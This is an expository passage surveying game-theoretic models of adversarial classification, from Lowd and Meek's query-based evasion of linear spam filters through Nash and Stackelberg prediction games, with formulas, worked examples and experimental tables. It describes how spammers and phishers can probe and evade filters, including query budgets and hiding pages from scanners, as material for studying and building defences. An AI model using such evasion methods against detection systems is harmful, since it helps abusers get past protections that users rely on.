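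- With continuous features, linear classifiers are (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε above zero, provided the adversary's cost is a weighted sum of its changes to the features. An adversary can get within 1% of the minimum, or closer still, for a modest number of extra queries.
- With yes-or-no features, linear classifiers are 2-learnable if every change costs the same. The adversary never has to pay more than twice the minimum.

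When features are yes-or-no, deciding whether a feature can ever change the filter's verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. The adversary may therefore be unable to work out the whole filter, but may still get past it at a reasonable cost.

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the continuous result to any classifier whose blocked items or accepted items form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Many anomaly detectors qualify, such as those that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour. Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries, but Nelson and colleagues proved that an adversary trying to minimise a weighted sum of its changes can get close to the minimum with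 polynomially many. Their adversary knows the features, can query any point and faces a fixed filter that always gives the same answer to the same item.

### How many queries it took

Lowd and Meek tested the yes-or-no case on two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer did not know them all and worked mainly from a list of English words, with a penalty of 1 for each word changed. The table gives results from 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and list.

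| Filter and word list | Median cost | Median ratio to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
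| Naive Bayes, 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In more than half of the runs the spammer made at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and it never made more than 50% extra, against a theoretical limit of 100%. These figures exclude runs in which the search could not start, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually solve this problem by starting from a different pair of messages. They also said that they had designed their method to be easy to analyse, and that someone who knew the field could manage with far fewer queries.

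### When full knowledge is a fair assumption

If the adversary can query the filter without penalty, a game in which it knows the filter completely is a good approximation, at least for these classifiers. An adversary that starts out knowing nothing about the filter soon evades it almost as well as one that knows it completely.

If queries have a cost, the adversary has to decide whether what it would learn justifies them. Suppose the provider with a Word filter and a Broad filter secretly picks one at random each morning, choosing Word with probability 0.39. A spammer who doesn't know which filter is in use sends Plain spam, at an expected cost of 4.39. A spammer who tests the filter first has a cost of 2 on Word days, by disguising its messages, and 4 on Broad days, for an average of 3.22. Knowing the filter is therefore worth 1.17 a day to the spammer, before subtracting the cost of testing.

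If a day's testing costs less than 1.17, the spammer will test, and the provider's expected loss rises from 2.22 to 4.17. A provider that assumed the spammer had full knowledge would have run Broad every day and lost only 3. If testing costs more than 1.17, the spammer stays ignorant. The assumption of full knowledge is then too pessimistic, and a provider that makes it loses 3 when it could have lost 2.22.

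An adversary who plans to send millions of messages can easily send 9,000 test messages first. Retraining the classifier helps the learner, but Lowd and Meek left open whether the knowledge needed to defeat a classifier today would still be useful tomorrow. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion attacks are impractical against systems that monitor network traffic, especially those whose models keep changing.

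### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

Later work sorts adversaries by what they know at the start. Biggio and Roli distinguish perfect, limited and zero knowledge, based on what the adversary knows about the four components of a classifier described earlier. They split limited knowledge into two cases. An adversary may lack only the original data and the trained parameters, or it may also be unsure of the learning algorithm.

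| Grade | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | known | known | known | known |
| Limited, algorithm known | similar data | known | known | estimated |
| Limited, algorithm unknown | similar data | known | guessed | estimated |
| Zero | similar data | partly guessed | guessed | estimated |

The bottom row has no blanks because an attacker who knows what a classifier is for can guess at its features and data. Lowd and Meek's theoretical adversary has limited knowledge because it knows the features and that the filter is linear, but not the data or the weights.

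Other schemes use different categories. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on web application firewalls, describes one by Suciu and colleagues with the categories features, algorithm, instances and leverage (what the attacker can change).

The older colour terms have caused a lot of confusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found that a "white-box" attacker knows the training data in some published papers but not in others, and that one paper calls the second kind "gray-box". They recommend instead describing the attacker's knowledge of each component of the system as perfect, limited or zero. A deployed classifier usually receives its inputs from software that prepares them, so an attacker who knows every parameter of the model but nothing about that software has only limited knowledge of the system.

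### What real adversaries seem to know

Apruzzese and colleagues, who included people from industry, describe spam detection at Facebook as four layers that a post has to get through. The first checks for automation, partly to stop rapid, repeated queries. The second checks for fake or stolen accounts, the third for unusual patterns of activity, and the last is a classifier that examines the content. A spammer whose post disappears typically can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This account doesn't measure how much spammers learn, but it undercuts the assumption that they get a reliable verdict for every test message.

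The 100 evasive phishing pages that NIST cites come from the same paper. They date from July 2022, when the commercial detector marked 9,174 inputs as uncertain. The researchers found no sign that the attackers had used gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input and are easiest to compute with access to the model's parameters. Most of the changes were to a company's name or logo, and phishers had been using such tricks for decades.

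The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. Two people judged the attackers' methods from screenshots, and as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, only the attacker could confirm how a page was made. In the slides for their conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." They also searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such counts depend on victims noticing and reporting attacks. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise.

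Crude methods may be good enough. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that both simple and optimised changes can seriously weaken detectors that recognise logos. If an adversary can succeed by guessing, its failure to compute a best response is weak evidence that it couldn't. A phishing page that gets past the detector must also fool a person, a constraint that the game models represent as a transformation cost. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) examines how users perceive such pages, and users recognise some of them easily.

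A 2021 contest shows how hard it is to measure the effort of learning about a classifier. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned a probability for each page submitted. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. These numbers are far below most of those in the 2005 experiments, though a probability gives an attacker more information than a yes or no. The two-person team that used 320 queries finished on the 42nd and last day, while a single contestant who used 608 had finished by day 12. The slower team had deliberately waited to see how others were doing, so the dates overstate the work involved. Still, the winners relied mostly on time and expertise, which a model that counts only the adversary's queries would leave out.

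More recent field data suggest that some phishers evade detection by hiding pages from scanners, which the games do not model. *TraceScope* (2026) reports a two-week pilot in which email security analysts supplied 71 web addresses, 46 of them phishing. Eighteen of the 71 sites blocked the automated browsers that the comparison systems relied on. *PhishLumos* (2025) draws on 6,020 phishing addresses from 103 campaigns that Japan's national incident response team had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners often failed to retrieve the phishing content. Neither finding is clear evidence of intent, because legitimate sites also block automated visitors and phishing pages soon go offline. But a phisher who hides a page from the scanner needs no knowledge of the classifier. The learner may then see nothing or an innocent page, whereas in the usual game it sees x′, the adversary's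 altered version of x.

Recent evidence on network intrusion relies more on argument than on observation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) holds that real attackers cannot access a deployed detector's gradients and that nobody designs these detectors for outsiders to query. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) cautions more generally that an attacker without gradients might still search by trial and error, learning from the model's mistakes without seeing its parameters.

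### If the ignorance ends

Security engineers have long objected to any defence that depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In machine learning, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading conference in the field. Some had appeared strong because standard attacks could get no useful gradients from them. The researchers circumvented seven of the nine with attacks built for the purpose. Biggio and Roli accordingly use an attacker with perfect knowledge as a worst-case test of how much damage an attack might do.

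Apruzzese and colleagues accept that test for research, but they defend work on defences against attackers with limited knowledge, who are the more likely threat. Defences cost money, so a company has reason to address common attacks first. They also cite a finding that attackers with limited knowledge may do almost as well as fully informed ones. That finding is weak evidence about evasion because it comes from work on privacy attacks, in which the attacker tries to discover whose data was used to train a model.

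The two-filter example gives a rough idea of how far a learner can rely on the adversary's ignorance. Let r be the probability that the spammer discovers which filter was drawn that morning. The provider's expected loss is 2.22 + 1.95r if it draws a filter each day, compared with a certain loss of 3 if it always runs Broad. Drawing is better as long as r is below 0.4. A provider that cannot estimate r, or that could not survive a day of heavy losses, has good reason to choose Broad anyway.

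The provider could also pick one of the two filters at random for each message, so that test messages would reveal only the odds. This satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because the spammer can know both filters and the odds, and the only secret is the random pick, which the provider replaces each time, much like a key. The weights of a single fixed filter are harder to protect, because every verdict reveals a little about them and the provider can change them only by retraining.

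## 2002 to 2017: worst-case adversaries and simultaneous play

A provider that does not know what a spammer wants can still prepare for the worst-case attack. Several classifiers from the 2000s do this by treating learning as a zero-sum game. Later models give the adversary its own cost function, which makes them less pessimistic but requires the learner to know much more about the adversary.

### Guarding against the worst data

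The earliest of these models deal with uncertain data in general. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes two of them. Lanckriet and colleagues (2002) considered a learner that knows only the mean and covariance of each class (the average of each feature and how the features vary together). Many distributions fit these statistics, and their classifier minimises the probability of error under the least favourable one. Geometrically, the method expands an ellipsoid around each class's mean until the two ellipsoids touch, then draws the boundary at that point. El Ghaoui and colleagues (2003) assumed instead that each feature of a training item lies somewhere in a known interval. If feature j can be off by up to δⱼ, a linear classifier's score can be off by up to Σ δⱼ|wⱼ|, so the learner trains against a score that is worse by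 that amount.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, looked at features that disappear after training, such as words that spammers stop using or pixels that fail in a camera. Their adversary can delete up to K features from each item by setting them to zero. Let yᵢ be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let αᵢⱼ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j from item i. The learner solves

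min over w of ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over αᵢ of [1 − yᵢ Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ(1 − αᵢⱼ)]₊

where each αᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, the αᵢⱼ for each item add up to K, and [·]₊ turns negative values into zero. The bracket is the hinge loss of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. It is zero once an item is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The constant C sets how much these losses count against keeping the weights small.

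The adversary's best move is to delete the K features with the largest yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, which contribute most to a correct decision. Suppose a spam message contains four words, and one filter gives them weights of 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, while another gives each a weight of 0.8. Both filters score the message 3.2. If the adversary deletes one word, the first filter's score can fall to 0.6, for a hinge loss of 0.4, while the second's falls only to 2.4, for no loss. The learner therefore spreads its weights over many features.

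Letting αᵢⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 makes the inner maximisation linear without changing its answer. Globerson and Roweis replace it with its dual, an equivalent minimisation, and merge this with the outer minimisation into a single quadratic programme. This avoids having to solve a maximum inside a minimum, which can be difficult. Standard software can solve the programme for around a thousand items with a thousand features.

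To use this method, the learner needs to know only that the adversary can make up to K deletions per item. It does not need to know the adversary's aims, what deletions cost the adversary or how likely each one is. The adversary in the formula chooses its deletions after w is fixed, so it effectively has full knowledge of the filter.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on two email collections, of 4,601 and 5,000 messages, training on only 50 messages at a time. On the first collection, it made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even without any deletions. On the second, it did better with up to 20 deleted words, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. These results are weak evidence about real adversaries, because the researchers deleted features from the test items at random and chose K using held-out items with the same number of deletions.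 In a similar test on handwritten digits, the best K for telling 4 from 7 was 25 when 50 pixels were missing, because random deletions do less harm than the worst ones.

A fraudster, however, wants profit, and the attack that harms a filter most is not always the most profitable. The worst-case adversary would delete a product's name and the link to the shop if these words gave a message away, even though the message would then sell nothing. The formula allows up to K deletions without penalty and none beyond that, so it includes no trade-off between getting through and keeping the message useful. The adversary also deletes words from legitimate mail to make it look like spam, which a spammer cannot do. A learner trained against this adversary may therefore lose accuracy by defending against attacks nobody would make.

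### A cost function for each player

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, replaced the worst-case adversary with one that minimises its own costs. Both players choose at the same time, with complete information, and neither randomises. Brückner and colleagues developed the model further in 2012. In their Nash logistic regression, w·x′ᵢ is the filter's score for an altered message x′ᵢ, a positive score means that the filter blocks the message, and the costs are

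- learner: Σ cᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·x′ᵢ)) + ρ · ½‖w‖²
- adversary: Σ kᵢ log(1 + exp(w·x′ᵢ)) + τ · (1/n) Σ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

These costs have the same form as the pair introduced earlier, with a logistic loss for each player. Each player's weights add up to 1, but cᵢ and kᵢ can differ, so the game can be general-sum. For instance, a provider might care most about large messages that fill its storage, while a spammer cares equally about every message.

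The adversary here represents all senders combined, including honest ones, so its cost rises with the score of any message, spam or not.

The learner here can choose any weights within some large limit, and the adversary can shift messages by any amount within a similar limit, whereas each player in the game of the Word and Broad filters had only two options. Each player's cost is also strictly convex in its own action, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, so each player has exactly one best response to any action by the other. That response changes smoothly as the other player's action changes. By a standard theorem, the game therefore has at least one equilibrium.

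### Ruling out a second equilibrium

The game may have more than one equilibrium, however. Suppose the only message is a legitimate newsletter with one feature, its style, which is negative if chatty and positive if formal. The style starts at 0, and ρ and τ are both 0.2. If the learner treats formal writing as a sign of spam, the sender should write chattily, which gives the learner a reason to keep treating formal writing that way. This is an equilibrium, with w = 1.18 and x′ = −1.18, and each player's loss is about 0.36. The reverse, with w = −1.18 and x′ = 1.18, is also an equilibrium, with the same losses. Staying at 0 is a third equilibrium, with a loss of 0.69 each. But if the learner plays its part of one of the first two equilibria and the sender plays its part of the other, each has a loss of about 1.75, much worse than if both had stayed at 0.

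Stronger regularisation, meaning larger ρ or τ, removes the extra equilibria by making large weights and large changes more expensive. In the newsletter example, only the equilibrium at 0 remains once ρτ reaches 1/4. For Nash logistic regression in general, Brückner and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if

ρτ ≥ n Σ cᵢkᵢ,

which becomes ρτ ≥ 1 when all messages have equal weight. If the adversary can change its messages cheaply, so that τ is small, the learner has to make ρ large.

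The proof uses the slopes of both cost functions. Let a be a pair of actions, one for each player, and let g(a) list the slope of each player's cost with respect to its own action, with the adversary's slopes rescaled by cᵢ/kᵢ. If a is an equilibrium, neither player can lower its cost by moving towards another pair b, so g(a)·(b − a) ≥ 0. If b is also an equilibrium, then g(b)·(a − b) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives

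(g(a) − g(b))·(a − b) ≤ 0.

Two equilibria are therefore impossible if this product is positive for every pair of different points. That holds if J, the matrix of derivatives of g, is positive definite, meaning that zᵀJz > 0 for every nonzero vector z. Brückner and colleagues split J into three parts and give a condition for each:

- **Curvature of the losses.** If both players' losses have the same second derivative, this part of zᵀJz is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so it cannot be negative. The two logistic losses above satisfy this condition.
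- **Regularisation against the slopes of the losses.** This part is positive if ρτ is large enough.
- **Remaining curvature of the regularisers.** This part cannot be negative if cᵢ = kᵢ for every message, or if the cost of altering one message does not depend on how the adversary alters the others.

Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a crucial restriction. It limits how much the two players' aims can differ, although the weights can still vary from message to message.

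The 2009 paper had claimed uniqueness under weaker conditions, with no lower limit on ρτ. Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The paper had inferred that the matrix J was positive definite from the signs of its eigenvalues, which is valid for symmetric matrices, but J is generally not symmetric. If J had rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), for example, its only eigenvalue would be 1, but z = (1, −1) would give zᵀJz = −2, so J would not be positive definite.

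### Finding the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues use two algorithms to find the equilibrium. One adds up how much each player could reduce its loss by changing only its own action, a total that is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere. At each step, it calculates both players' best responses and moves the players part of the way towards them, far enough to reduce the total. This avoids the endless switching of a learner that always jumps to its best response. The algorithm usually needs only a few steps, but each step involves solving several optimisation problems, and training took up to 150 times as long as for the corresponding ordinary classifier.

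The other algorithm, called extragradient descent, takes a trial step that lowers each player's cost, measures the slopes at the new point, and uses them to take the real step from the old point. Each step is fast, but the algorithm often needs several thousand of them.

The theorem requires the loss to have a second derivative everywhere, but the SVM's hinge loss has a corner where none exists. For the Nash SVM, Brückner and colleagues smoothed the corner with a piece of a cosine curve. They wanted an SVM version because an SVM's weights depend on only some of the training messages, while the weights in Nash logistic regression generally depend on all of them.

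### Tests on stored mail

In the 2009 experiments, Brückner and Scheffer used two collections, one of 65,000 public emails and one of 40,000 private emails. They trained filters on 200 messages drawn from the oldest 6,000 in each collection and tested them on later mail. The Nash filter clearly outperformed an ordinary SVM and logistic regression, but did no better than a version in which the adversary's loss was exactly the opposite of the learner's. Modelling the adversary's aims separately helped only when the researchers gave the players different costs, with the learner's cost of storing a message proportional to its file size. The Nash filter then used less storage than the other filters at almost every level of legitimate mail delivered.

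The 2012 experiments used four collections, each with 75,000 to 170,000 emails. In one test, the learner trained on 400 messages, and the adversary saw a different 400 and altered them according to its equilibrium strategy. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions. This score combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect score is 1.

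| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters in the table are forms of logistic regression. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter scored 0.013 higher than the other filter when the adversary altered its messages and 0.033 lower when it did not. A provider that wants the higher average score should therefore pick the Nash filter only if it thinks the chance of facing such an adversary is above about 72%. On the mailing-list mail, the threshold is about 14%.

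Another test compared the filters on real mail that arrived after the training period. Brückner and colleagues divided the later mail in each collection into 20 periods and counted how often one filter did significantly better than another across 80 comparisons. Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression 59 times and lost 5 times, and the Nash SVM beat the ordinary SVM 65 times and lost twice. Against a worst-case filter that allowed for up to 25 deleted words per spam message, the Nash SVM won 57 times and lost 3 times. An SVM with the smoothed loss but no adversary performed worst, so the new loss function does not explain the improvement.

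These results are encouraging, but the senders of this mail were not responding to the filters in the experiment, and their messages may also have changed for other reasons. The advantage was smaller on TREC 2007, whose messages span only a few months. It also shrank as the filters trained on more messages, up to 3,200. A large provider has far more training data, so it might gain little.

The adversary's costs were also hard for the learner to estimate. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate τ by training on older mail and testing on newer mail. Changing τ hardly affected performance on the newer mail but strongly affected performance on mail that arrived later still. They concluded that τ is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of future mail or other knowledge of the adversary. The game assumes complete information, which means that the learner already knows τ.

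### Is it safe to play the Nash strategy?

Brückner and Scheffer set three conditions for playing the Nash strategy: the adversary plays it too, the equilibrium is unique, and the adversary knows nothing about the chosen model. Each condition can be checked against what is known about spam.

Real spammers probably do not calculate equilibrium strategies, which would require knowing, among other things, how much a blocked legitimate message costs the provider. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined showed no sign of optimisation. The game also treats many senders as one adversary, although none of them minimises the group's total cost. In theory, a learner can do arbitrarily badly against an adversary that departs from the equilibrium. But in the 2012 experiments the learner did fairly well even when the two players worked from different samples of mail, and it lost at most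 0.033 when the adversary changed nothing. A malicious sender willing to lose money to cause damage would be a harder test, and Brückner and Scheffer acknowledged in 2009 that the minimax strategy might be better against one.

The provider has more control over uniqueness, because it can increase ρ until the condition holds. With the value of τ = 8 that Brückner and colleagues used for Nash logistic regression, ρ must be at least 0.125 to meet the condition if all messages have equal weight. When ρ was a quarter of the required value, repeated runs from different starting points still reached the same equilibrium, and they began to fail or disagree only at lower values. But the provider needs a reliable estimate of τ to calculate the required minimum, and increasing ρ too far makes the filter less sensitive to real differences between messages.

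Keeping the adversary uninformed is the hardest condition to meet, since spammers can test the filter. In this game, seeing the learner's exact equilibrium filter would not change what the adversary does, because its equilibrium strategy is already its best response to that filter. But a real filter also depends on the provider's particular training messages, and a spammer who tests it can exploit its peculiarities. And if the adversary is going to see the filter anyway, the provider might do better to choose a different one with the adversary's response in mind. For this reason, Brückner and Scheffer turned to a model in which the learner moves first. Brückner and colleagues also defend simultaneous play, arguing that treating the adversary as fully informed is usually too pessimistic because providers do not publish full details of their filters.

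### Choosing filters at random

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) proposed randomising the filter to hide it from attackers. Earlier work had suggested that an attacker unsure of the exact classifier must change its messages more to get the same share past the filter. In their SVM version, the learner chooses a mean and a spread for each weight, then draws the weights from normal distributions. The adversary does the same for each feature of its messages. Both players know the expected cost functions, so the adversary can work out the learner's equilibrium distribution but not the weights the learner draws.

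Rota Bulò and colleagues report that their method balances detection and false alarms better than earlier secure classifiers did on handwritten digits, spam and malware, even against attacks it was not designed for. But their cost functions give a player no reason to randomise. Each player's cost is convex in its own action, and the average of a convex function over random values is never lower than its value at their mean. A learner that could set every spread to zero would therefore never do worse by doing so. If the weights stay random at equilibrium, it is because the game requires some minimum spread.

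By contrast, players in the game analysed by Dritsoula and colleagues usually have to randomise. The attacker chooses one of several kinds of attack, and the learner chooses which kinds of activity to flag. An attack v gives the attacker a reward R(v), but the attacker loses c_d if the attack is flagged. The learner loses whatever the attacker gains, plus c_fa for each normal user it flags. In most cases the best responses form a cycle, as with the Word and Broad filters, so no equilibrium exists in fixed strategies.

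Suppose an intruder can scan a network slowly, at medium speed or fast, for rewards of 1, 3 and 6. The intruder loses 10 if flagged, there are four normal users for every intruder, and the learner loses 5 for each false alarm. These invented numbers give the following equilibrium.

| Speed | Reward | Share of normal users | Probability of a flag | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 70% | 0% | 40% |
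| Medium | 3 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Fast | 6 | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The flagging probabilities leave the intruder with an expected payoff of 1 at any speed. At the two higher speeds, the intruder attacks just often enough that the learner's gain from catching attacks equals its cost from false alarms. In the general formula, if p is the probability that a user is an attacker and P(v) is the share of normal users who behave like v, the share of attacks is

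((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) · P(v)

for any activity that the learner flags some of the time but not always. Within this range, the attacker copies the pattern of normal behaviour.

The learner can produce these probabilities with simple rules that flag every activity whose reward to the attacker is above some threshold. In the example, it flags both higher speeds 20% of the time, only fast scans 30% of the time and nothing the other 50%. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the learner needs only these threshold rules at equilibrium. With ten possible activities, this reduces the number of rules to consider from 1,024 to 11. The method assumes that attackers keep their reward even when caught, as the maker of a malicious app might before an app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say it does not fit a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone sees them.

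Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) showed in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the attacker and the classifier may both need to randomise in zero-sum games too. They also showed that an approximate equilibrium always exists when both can randomise.

In the network example, the learner's expected cost is 2.8 per intruder, with 1 from the attack and 1.8 from false alarms. The best fixed rule, flagging only fast scans, would raise this to 5 because the intruder would switch to medium speed. As with the two spam filters, the intruder may know the probability of each rule but not which one was drawn. If it could see the rule before choosing a speed, it would pick the fastest scan that the rule did not flag. The learner's expected cost would then be 5.9, higher than with the best fixed rule.

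## 2009 to 2022: one player moves first

Spammers test filters, and providers study the spam they receive, but models of simultaneous play leave this out. From 2009, several researchers therefore modelled adversarial learning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. They disagreed about which player should lead.

### When the adversary leads

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, asked whether the arms race between spammers and filters ever ends. In their game the adversary picks a transformation T and applies it to all its items. The learner sees the result and deploys the classifier with the lowest expected cost, which lets an item x through if

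c_miss · P(+) P_T(x|+) ≤ c_fa · P(−) P(x|−).

Here c_miss is the cost of a missed bad item, c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, and P_T(x|+) is the distribution of bad items after the transformation. The adversary can predict this reply, so it picks the T that earns the most from the items that still get through. Each of these items earns g − a × (total change to its features).

No formula gives the best T. Kantarcioglu and colleagues estimated the profit of each candidate from random samples and searched with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. They tested this on simulated items with six features and g = 1. When both kinds of error were equally bad for the learner, 19% of bad items got through unaltered, and this rose to nearly 50% when the adversary could change items without penalty. With a = 0.2, however, the best transformation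 they found raised the adversary's profit only from 0.193 to 0.204. They concluded that a learner should prefer features that are hard for the adversary to change, such as the address of the sending computer.

In *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning*, Liu and Chawla (2009) also studied games with a leader and a follower, and tested a local search on real spam.

Brückner and Scheffer objected to letting the adversary move first. If the adversary reveals how the data will change, the learner has an ordinary training problem. In practice, the difficulty is that the learner must choose a model before seeing the new data.

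This order of moves makes more sense as a model of long-run adaptation, provided the learner is the quicker player. In the game of the Word and Broad filters, if the provider retrains as soon as the spam changes, the spammer settles on Plain spam, as it would if it moved first. But if the spammer is quicker, it incurs a cost of 2 when the provider runs Word and 4 when it runs Broad, and has no reason to settle. Kantarcioglu and colleagues state that neither player will want to move once the game reaches its equilibrium, even if they play again. For the adversary, this depends on the learner replying before the adversary can benefit from a change.

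### A programme inside a programme

In the Stackelberg prediction game of Brückner and Scheffer, the learner leads. The players have the same kinds of cost as before. The learner solves

min over w, max over x′ in R(w), of Σ cᵢ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ · ½‖w‖²

where R(w) contains every x′ that minimises the adversary's cost,

Σ kᵢ m(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + τ · (1/n) Σ ½‖φ(x′ᵢ) − φ(xᵢ)‖².

This is a bilevel programme because the learner's problem has the adversary's problem as a constraint. The maximum reflects the pessimistic assumption that an adversary with several equally good replies will choose the one that is worst for the learner.

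Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel programmes are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. To calculate its loss from a single filter, the learner has to solve the adversary's whole problem, and that loss may change abruptly as the filter changes.

A spam message with one feature shows the problem. The feature starts at 1, and the adversary can lower it, but not below 0. The filter's score is the weight w times the feature. If the adversary's loss is the score and τ is 4, its best reply is to lower the feature to 1 − w/4, or to 0 once w reaches 4. For weights up to 4, the altered message therefore scores w(1 − w/4), which rises to 1 at w = 2 and falls back to 0 at w = 4. For larger weights the score stays at 0. The curve has a corner at w = 4, where it has no single slope, and is flat beyond that point. A learner that starts with a weight of 5 and tries small changes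 will find no difference in the score, so it can't tell that a smaller weight would be better.

The usual approach is to replace the inner problem with the equations and inequalities that its solution must satisfy. Each limit on the data then adds a condition that either the feature is at its limit or the limit has no effect. The number of combinations doubles with each limit. Brückner and Scheffer note that approximate methods work only on small problems of this kind and may fail to reach even a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

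### One reply for each filter

Brückner and Scheffer avoid these difficulties by restricting the game. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The adversary's loss m is a convex function of the score, with a slope that changes continuously.
- The transformation cost is the squared distance between the old and new features, as in the formula above.
- The feature space is unrestricted, so every list of numbers is φ(x) for some possible item x.

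With these assumptions, the adversary has only one best reply in terms of features. The filter's score is w·φ(x), so only movement along w changes it. Moving in any other direction would cost the adversary something and gain it nothing. The altered item therefore has the features

φ(x′ᵢ) = φ(xᵢ) + sᵢw

for some number sᵢ, which is negative when the adversary wants a lower score. (Brückner and Scheffer call this number τᵢ, but here τ is the weight on the transformation cost.) The new score is w·φ(xᵢ) + sᵢ‖w‖².

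The adversary keeps moving until a further step would cost as much as it saves. Setting the slope of its total cost to zero gives

sᵢ = −(n kᵢ/τ) · m′(w·φ(xᵢ) + sᵢ‖w‖²),

where m′ is the slope of the adversary's loss. Since that loss is convex and the transformation cost curves upwards everywhere, exactly one sᵢ satisfies the equation. Two different messages may still have the same features, in which case the adversary doesn't care which it sends. But the filter gives them the same score, so the learner doesn't care either, and the inner maximum disappears. What remains is a single problem:

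min over w and s of Σ cᵢ ℓ(w·φ(xᵢ) + sᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + ρ · ½‖w‖²

with the equation for sᵢ as a constraint for each item.

A filter with w = (2, 1), so that ‖w‖² = 5, gives a spam message with features (1, 1) a score of 3. Let τ = 4 and all messages have the same weight, kᵢ = 1/n. If the adversary's loss is the score, the loss has a slope of 1 everywhere and sᵢ = −1/4. The features become (0.5, 0.75) and the score falls by 1.25, to 1.75.

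This example also shows what the learner gains by moving first. In simultaneous play, the learner takes the altered message as fixed, so it would expect doubling the weights to double its score to 3.5. But the amount by which the adversary lowers the score grows with the square of the weights. With w = (4, 2), the unaltered message would score 6 and the adversary would lower that by 5, leaving a score of 1. A learner that moves first takes this response into account. If it can only scale the original weights, it gets the highest score for the altered spam, 1.8, by multiplying them by 1.2.

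The restrictions make the model less realistic. If a feature records whether a word occurs in a message, no message can have the features (0.5, 0.75). Brückner and Scheffer's tests represented emails with such yes-or-no features, so the reply in the theorem only approximates what a sender could do. The adversary in the example also pays to lower its score from 3 to 1.75, although the filter still blocks the message. A real spammer would either get below the threshold or leave the message unchanged. Theorem 1 does not directly cover this all-or-nothing aim, because a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold is neither convex nor smooth.

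The single problem is generally not convex. If the losses are smooth enough, a standard method, sequential quadratic programming, can solve it by repeatedly replacing it with a simpler problem that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. However, the method may stop at a local optimum, so the filter it finds may not be the learner's best commitment.

### Three kinds of sender

Brückner and Scheffer consider three losses for the adversary, who again stands for all senders combined. If the filter and costs are the same as above and the learner uses logistic loss, the senders would change the scores of a spam message and a legitimate message as follows.

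| Senders' loss | Spam scoring 3 | Legitimate mail scoring −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| Linear | 1.75 | −4.25 |
| Logistic | 1.91 | −3.06 |

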